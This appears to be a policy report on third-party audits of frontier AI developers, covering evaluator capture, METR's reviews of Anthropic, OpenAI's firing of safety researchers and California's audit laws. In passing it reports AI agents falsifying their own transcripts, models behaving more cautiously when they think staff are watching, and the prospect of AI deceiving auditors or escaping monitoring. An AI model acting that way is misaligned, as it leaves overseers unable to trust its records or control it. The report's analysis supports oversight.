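One obstacle is that an auditor can examine everything it receives without learning what the company left out. An employee can disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper suggests paying whistleblowers to report hidden activity and developing technical ways to prove how a company used its chips.

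Protecting confidentiality is also difficult because the evidence an auditor wants may be a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but the method still needs too much computing power to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that keeps each side's information from the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

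The top levels also need continuous monitoring. Placing auditors inside the company is a simple way to provide some of this, and American regulators already do it at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI backed a bipartisan bill in Congress to embed outside evaluators in frontier developers. An embedded auditor would not by itself bring an audit up to AAL-3, because the company might still control what the auditor could see.

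The paper also warns that AI systems may eventually deceive auditors, and in January it estimated that they were "at least a few months" from being able to do so in a very sophisticated way. In July, OpenAI's agents put false entries in their transcripts. This was far from a plan to defeat an audit, but AAL-2 auditors rely on samples of a company's logs, and even an honest company might now supply logs that its agents had altered. The July incident is a good reason to require tamper-resistant records at AAL-2, although the paper introduces them only at the top two levels.

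### Conclusions that expire

Developers change their systems so often that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Under the proposal, each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor reviewed it.

Different parts of the company would need checks at different intervals. An auditor might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year and look at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur. Automated tools would monitor the settings and behaviour that change fastest.

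For example, an auditor might conclude that a sandbox has no route to the internet as long as its network settings stay the same. On 20 September, a misconfiguration at OpenAI gave a model such a route. If an auditor had relied on staff to report changes, its conclusion would probably have stood, because staff can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. A tool that compared the settings with the approved ones might have withdrawn the conclusion immediately.

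According to the paper, there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to cancel an audit's conclusion. If every small update cancels it, auditors will spend their time renewing certificates, but if only major releases do, a small change to a filter could make the conclusion wrong without cancelling it.

The offshore scheme could also put an expiry date on verifiers' reports, which would make overdue tests harder to ignore. Missing a yearly test doubles a riser valve's average probability of failure on demand, but the verifier's last favourable report does not automatically lapse.

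### Comparison with the offshore scheme

Appendix E of the plan by Brundage and colleagues draws on six fields: food safety, consumer products, safety-critical systems engineering, aviation, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into computer systems) and financial auditing. They did not base the plan on offshore verification, though they cite a 2014 conference paper called "SEMS after the audits" in passing, on how oversight tends to follow disasters. SEMS usually stands for the safety management systems that American offshore operators must have. The plan is still similar to offshore verification in several ways.

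| Feature | Offshore verification | The 2026 audit plan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Critical equipment and the duty holder's testing of it | The company's claims, systems, hardware and governance |
| Critical items | A list that the law requires, open to the verifier's comments | No required list |
| Standards | A performance standard for each item | Company policies, regulations and industry practice |
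| Findings | The duty holder must take appropriate action and record it | The auditor recommends remedies |
| Disagreement | The duty holder must keep the verifier's reservation and consider it | The auditor states its reservations in the report, and arbitration can settle disputes |
| Reports | Go to the duty holder; the regulator can inspect them | Go to the board and executives, and sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
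| Expiry | No automatic expiry | Conclusions lapse after material changes |
| Oversight | The duty holder must choose a competent verifier, and HSE can act if it doesn't | Accreditation and a body that inspects auditors |

The paper says that financial auditing offers "perhaps the richest set of analogies", and its proposal reflects this. A financial auditor starts with the company's statements and checks whether they are credible, while an offshore verifier starts with the equipment that prevents accidents, whether or not the company has made any claims about it. An auditor who starts with claims has little to verify if a developer makes few. The paper therefore proposes that auditors also judge companies against outside standards, but it acknowledges that existing regulations contain few substantive ones.

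A required list of critical safeguards would help at AAL-2, where the auditor is allowed to look widely but has only a few months. Without a list, the auditor has to guess where the important safeguards are. OpenAI might well have left its package service off such a list, but an auditor who compared the list with a network diagram could have asked why the sandboxes depended on an unlisted service.

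The two designs also treat reservations differently. Under the audit plan, the board would receive the auditor's reservations in the full report and could file them without acting on them, whereas an offshore duty holder may have to explain to an inspector why it went ahead despite reservations. A rule like the offshore one would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations after an incomplete repair.

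### Measures against box-ticking

The proposal includes safeguards against audits becoming mere paperwork. Auditors would choose their own tests and keep the contents secret from the company. They would also interview staff to find out whether practice matches written procedures, and document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it.

Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then specialise in areas such as biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their staff and quality controls. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised evaluators of frontier AI, so they suggest training academics to help. A specialist without this training could still do technical work under a lead auditor.

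A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Governments would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) had already recommended such oversight, to keep audits from becoming "safety washing".

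Accreditation would be closer to Britain's old certification regime than to offshore verification in that it would rely on a list of approved firms. Such a list is not enough, since the old regime missed serious faults even though the government audited the authorities it had approved.

The plan addresses some causes of paper verification better than others. A company-wide audit gives the auditor a better chance of finding omissions like those in offshore equipment lists, especially at AAL-3. Setting expiry dates for audit conclusions would also help with postponed tests, if someone outside the company noticed when a conclusion lapsed.

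Vague standards remain a problem. If a developer promises only "acceptable" risk, an auditor who can set its own pass mark could still test a filter, but another auditor might choose an easier mark, and the company could hire that one instead. Common criteria would prevent this, but the paper says no generally accepted set is detailed enough. Dean Ball, a co-author, has written that frontier models have no safety or security standards. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he argued against imposing them for now because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

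The plan does least to address findings that recur, as blocked deluge nozzles did offshore. An auditor of auditors would check whether the auditor had done its job, but could not make the developer fix anything.

The PCAOB's record also suggests that inspection can expose box-ticking without stopping it. According to the paper, PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found auditors being too procedural and paying too little attention to detail, years after the reforms that followed Enron. The most promising remedy in the paper is to have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the first auditor had only checked that a filter's test records were complete, the second could run the test and find out whether the filter worked.

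### Criticism of the approach

Most of the published criticism concerns independent AI audits in general. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticizes a proposal from the non-profit Fathom, under which the government would license private verifiers. Developers who opted in would get partial protection from liability. Scholl compares these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, and any penalties for bad ratings came years later.

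Fathom helps to fund AVERI and employs one of the audit paper's co-authors, but the paper is more cautious than Fathom about liability. It warns that broad liability protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off, and it calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. The oversight body it proposes could address part of Scholl's objection about late penalties if it repeated audits routinely instead of waiting for a disaster.

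The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. The January 2026 proposal is broader because it includes social harms, but it does not list discrimination as an example.

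A wider scope also makes an audit's results less certain. Anka Reuel, another co-author, told NPR that moving from one model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, keeps adding sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor could deal with this by reporting precise measurements, such as a monitor's miss rate, separately from its broader judgement of the company, because a single overall grade would hide how much less certain the broader judgement is.

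Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the center's analysis, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. The audit plan relies mainly on customers, insurers and government buyers to press developers, and leaves open whether the law should require audits. That pressure might persuade a company to improve before its next contract, but if an auditor found a broken sandbox, someone would need the authority to stop the tests that day.

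## AI evaluators and the companies that choose, admit and pay them

An evaluator that finds a broken sandbox also has to be willing to report it. That may be hard if the developer chose the evaluator, controls what it can see and will decide whether to invite it back. Capture, in which an evaluator's judgement shifts in favour of such a company, can happen without bribery or even a conscious decision. For example, an evaluator may ask fewer questions about a subject that annoyed the company last time.

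### How capture works

The most familiar cause is repeat business. Suppose an evaluator has found something embarrassing and is tempted to tone it down. Let *p* be the extra chance of losing the client by reporting the finding in full, and *V* the value of that client's future work. Let *q* be the chance that someone later exposes a softened report, and *L* what the exposure would cost the evaluator. An evaluator who cared only about its own interests would soften the report when:

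$$pV > qL$$

If full reporting adds a 20% chance of losing a client worth $3 million, it costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. If being caught softening the report would cost $5 million, softening it is more profitable than reporting fully when the chance of being caught is below 12%. These figures are invented, and many evaluators care about more than their own interests, but the example shows that a reform can reduce the temptation by lowering the expected loss from full reporting or by making a softened report easier to catch.

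*V* can be access rather than money. Even an evaluator that refuses every fee can't study unreleased models unless the company lets it in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure. Because developers take part voluntarily, assessors who want to see the next model have a reason to avoid findings that would damage the relationship.

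A company that controls publication can remove a finding after the evaluator has written it up. An evaluator who expects this may leave the finding out, in which case there is no deletion for anyone to discover.

Capture can also happen through careers. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may be reviewing friends' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves between developers and evaluators in either direction. Such a period would be awkward in a small field where developers have trained many of the people who understand frontier models.

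All these pressures are worse because there are few developers, so losing one client could remove a large share of an evaluator's work. Evaluators are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. A developer that fell out with METR would struggle to replace it, so METR has some bargaining power that a new evaluator lacks.

### What protects offshore verifiers

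Offshore duty holders also choose and pay their verifiers, and have only a few firms to pick from. The rule against checking one's own work gives some protection, since engineers who move from an operator to a verification firm can't approve their old designs. Duty holders must also keep a verifier's reservations on file.

The filing rule makes it easier to catch a duty holder that ignores a warning, because an inspector can compare the warning with what happened next. It is less help in catching a verifier who should have written a warning but didn't. For that, an inspector would have to examine the equipment for faults the verifier should have reported, as HSE's specialists did to some extent in their pilot inspections.

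There is almost no evidence on how well these protections work, apart from verifiers' favourable opinion of their own independence. A better test would compare verifiers chosen by duty holders with verifiers chosen by someone else, but this can't be done offshore because duty holders choose all the verifiers.

### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors' reports went to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, and the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

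Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust in smoke), but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

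Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant's reading as within the limit when it was above the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a plant in the middle of the range would have moved to about the 42nd percentile. This improvement was modest compared with the change in the reports, and it came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

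Random assignment and central payment reduced *p* in the inequality almost to zero, because a plant could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. Back-checks increased *q*. The researchers introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Copying only the central pool might have a much smaller effect.

The trial was also easier to run than an AI version would be. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions again, but a second evaluator can repeat a review of an AI company only if the company grants similar access. Gujarat's regulator had numerical limits, so the researchers could tell exactly when a report was false, which would not be possible with a vague AI standard.

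Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do the same job. AI has only a handful of developers and a few specialised evaluators, so random assignment might give evaluators work outside their expertise, such as sending a biologist to check a sandbox. The gains might also be smaller, since there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The trial also showed more generally that auditors' reports change with their incentives, which probably applies to AI.

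### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, which depends on Anthropic for access but not for fees, has reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Its first review, published in October 2025, covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it. Anthropic provided METR with unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

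METR (2026) reviewed another sabotage report in March, this one on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed both versions and explained the differences in an appendix. Readers could therefore tell which weaknesses Anthropic had corrected after METR saw the earlier version. METR also used its own measurements of the model and research by others, so it did not rely only on what Anthropic chose to supply.

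In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were badly framed and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

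METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It then published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to cover Anthropic's planned corrections. Neither version of the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because Anthropic's report made no claims about it.

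Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of it for METR, using only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes after its comments. This is reassuring about that review, but readers could not have known whether Anthropic had vetoed an earlier one.

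METR had much more access for two reports it published on 5 November. Over about eleven weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. That conclusion must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which was urging the industry to slow down and planned to sell shares to the public later that month.

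In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The main restriction this time was on the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The list is a little like an offshore reservation in that it leaves a record someone can follow up. But an HSE inspector can ask to see the file behind a reservation, and no official had a similar right to see what Anthropic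 removed.

METR published several criticisms in these reviews that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, which suggests that METR was not captured. The reviews are weaker evidence of how it would handle a very serious finding. In both reviews on automated research, METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low, and if that was true, a captured evaluator would have written the same thing as an honest one. A second evaluator with the same access could have helped to show whether METR was captured.

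### Who pays METR

METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes none for any of its risk assessments. Donors pay for the work. In August, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But developers give METR free use of their models for both research and evaluations.

Donations remove the threat of a lost fee and let METR choose projects that no developer would commission, but developers can still withdraw access. METR reduced this threat in one project by working with four companies together, because a company that withdrew would have to explain why it left when its rivals stayed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers that project, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took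 part. Each company received a private report. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

### From the September pledges to contracts

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. They would have about the same access as each developer's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord, which requires signatories to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their internal controls work.

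Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that helped design its controls, which the offshore rules would forbid. The accord does assign an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

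The companies were meanwhile negotiating terms with evaluators. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* quoted two unnamed people as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

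In a recent example of the dispute, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed, but the change in emphasis still matters because most people will know the report from its summary.

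Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic also divided its evaluators into three tiers.

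| Tier | Evaluator in October 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact |

Anthropic can redact only information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier agreement, which gave Anthropic a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

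However, the tiers create a new incentive. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio may be entirely unaffected, but an evaluator whose future access depends on the company's decision has a reason to please the company.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, which can't choose its resident examiners or ask them to leave, Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

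Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be financially independent. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, this means, for example, holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. METR can meet that condition because donors support it. It is less clear how a commercial evaluator could. Anthropic is also working with one such company, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

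Auditors who work inside a company also risk being captured by it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. He also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points seem right, but they conflict, because the conversations that teach auditors the most are also likely to lead to friendships with staff.

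Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI lab's employees, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator who uses a staff account might therefore see slightly safer behaviour than a customer would, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

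Evaluators also depend on the employees who talk to them. About a week before 8 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied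 sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak up.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. They also said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company generally keeps employment matters private and did not publish its evidence.

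Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator. But even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from helping, because those who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it. They may then tell an evaluator less than they know.

Clear written rules about what staff may share would help with this and also protect the company's secrets. Anthropic says its staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about the excluded categories. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The rules should also bar the company from punishing staff for honest answers, because private interviews would be of little use without that protection.

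Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. On 9 October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. On 22 October METR published the vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had therefore not blocked all publication by METR, although the testing may have begun before the dismissals.

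### The companies' case

Developers have good reasons to want some say over which evaluators they admit. An embedded evaluator may learn how to build a better model, and could take that knowledge to a rival or have it stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but an organisation with employee-level access to a frontier developer is an attractive target.

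Publishing evidence can also increase the danger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risk that METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a second evaluator or a government official who is bound to secrecy.

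No accreditation scheme yet identifies who is competent to do this work, and the developers know better than most outsiders which organisations understand their systems. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. It has a point, since a reviewer who misreads an experiment could cause needless alarm. But an evaluator could correct such mistakes after hearing the company's comments, without letting the company block the report.

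A company may cooperate less if it has no choice about the audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement. METR got eleven weeks of data and interviews from a company that had invited it, whereas an unwelcome auditor might get only documents.

These arguments justify security checks, confidentiality and a chance to correct errors, but not letting the company pick the evaluator. For example, a company could object to a particular evaluator on stated security grounds, and someone else could name the replacement.

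Some of the proposed protections could increase capture. According to The Indian Express, the companies and evaluators have discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams, which would make private interviews difficult. They have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations instead of individuals, each evaluation organisation would depend on a single developer.

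### Comparing the remedies

In their appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may end up approving whatever it does. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work. The table compares their main options with changes to who chooses the evaluator and who controls publication.

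| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Fear of losing a fee | Company controls access; donors may lose interest |
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing a fee, with steadier funding | Company may still choose the evaluator |
| Payment by insurers | Evaluator answers to someone who wants an accurate estimate | Losses too large for the insurer to cover |
| Assignment by a third party | Company can't replace a critical evaluator | Too few evaluators; the assigner may have its own interests |
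| Right to publish | Company can't suppress a conclusion | Redacted evidence; pressure before the evaluator writes |

Donations have worked well for METR, but they are an unreliable basis for a permanent system, and pooled fees would be steadier. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues suggest that even a small levy could sometimes pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue.

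Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive should work for ordinary losses, such as a data breach, but less well for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an investigation into the larger one.

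Assigning evaluators to developers would most directly address evaluators' interest in repeat business. The assigner, perhaps a state agency as in one legal proposal, could match evaluators to the subject rather than choose them at random, and move them to another developer every few years. But until there are more evaluators, the assigner would often have only one or two suitable candidates, and rotation would lose some of what METR has learned about Anthropic.

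Developers can introduce a right to publish faster than any other remedy, and Anthropic has largely given METR this right. The right would be more useful if every contract also let the evaluator say what it had asked for and not received. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result can refuse to provide the data and leave the evaluator with nothing to publish.

Of these changes, taking the choice of evaluator away from the company probably matters more than changing who pays. METR has shown that an evaluator can work without fees from developers, but it still needs them to grant access, and the reform in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them. The Gujarat trial also used back-checks, which AI companies could adopt now. A September letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators asks developers to admit several evaluation groups and give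 them the same access as their own safety staff. If someone other than the developer picked a second group to repeat part of the first group's work, the first group would risk being caught if it softened its findings.

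## Laws on AI verifiers in California, Illinois and the European Union

By late November 2026, few laws let anyone except the developer help choose who evaluates its models. California had passed rules for auditors but did not require developers to hire one. Illinois had made annual audits compulsory from 2028. The European Union relied on a voluntary code, backed by a regulator that can send in its own experts. California's government had also proposed a stricter scheme, much closer to the offshore one.

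| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on the most capable models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Older models must comply by August 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | None fixed |
| California SB 53, on frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | Possible amendments |
| California SB 813, on verification organizations | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
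| California AB 1405, on registering auditors | Signed | Registry due by 1 December 2027; unregistered audits illegal from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Annual audits from 2028 |
| California's November report | Proposals only | Legislators return on 7 December |

### California's two kinds of auditor

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for a higher status. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

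Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether Anthropic follows its own policy would probably be covered. A research project that tests a filter for reasons other than compliance might not be.

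To register, an auditor must describe its services, list its accreditations and supply a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law requires auditors to have competent staff, but it does not require the agency to test that competence before registering an auditor.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than the offshore ones. Auditors can't evaluate a system that they materially designed, developed or operated for the company. They can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators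 dropped this restriction.

Reasonable payment from the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. SB 813's higher tier similarly allows payment at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier could still favour the company in the hope of repeat business, which is probably the stronger temptation.

The auditor's report must state the scope of the audit, the results and supporting evidence, suitable remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also identify anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. A company could avoid disclosing some omissions by agreeing a narrow scope. If a contract excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, as METR's did in July, the report would not have to disclose that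 the auditor had not assessed it.

The auditor gives this report to the company and keeps a copy for at least ten years. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, send it to the state or correct the faults it describes. The agency could obtain the information if it investigated a complaint against the auditor. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

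The law treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's standards, it counts them as meeting its rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Those standards require competence, but the board would have to decide whether an accountant knew enough to test a sandbox.

SB 813 creates the higher tier, whose members are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must write criteria for admitting IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. It must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

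An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its methods, governance, funding and any changes to its application. The state would not learn from these reports what the IVO found at OpenAI or Anthropic.

SB 813 explicitly says that it does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and AB 1405 does not require this either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a stronger version of SB 813 would have had a state commission publish minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. Legislators removed the commission and its standards, so the remaining bill lets the state decide who may audit a model but not how safe the model has to be.

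Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The registry must open by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The order does not change the date the ban on unregistered audits takes effect, so registration will be voluntary for up to 13 months.

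### California's November 2026 report

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers. The agency responded in November with the report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". Four outside experts advised on it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report's recommendations would need legislation.

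Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that large developers would have to meet during training and development as well as after release. The standards would cover research models like the one behind most of the July attack. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess the models continually and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises a report by the Anadolu news agency.

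Sending findings straight to the regulator goes further than the offshore scheme, in which the verifier reports to the duty holder. It would also let officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November reports. But employees may say less to a verifier if they know that everything goes to the state. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the findings and supporting evidence, but not the names of the staff who helped.

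The state could also revoke an IVO's licence for lack of independence or technical skill. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the report recommends only that the state consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect that having the state assign evaluations would help.

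The emergency power is more definite and would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate.

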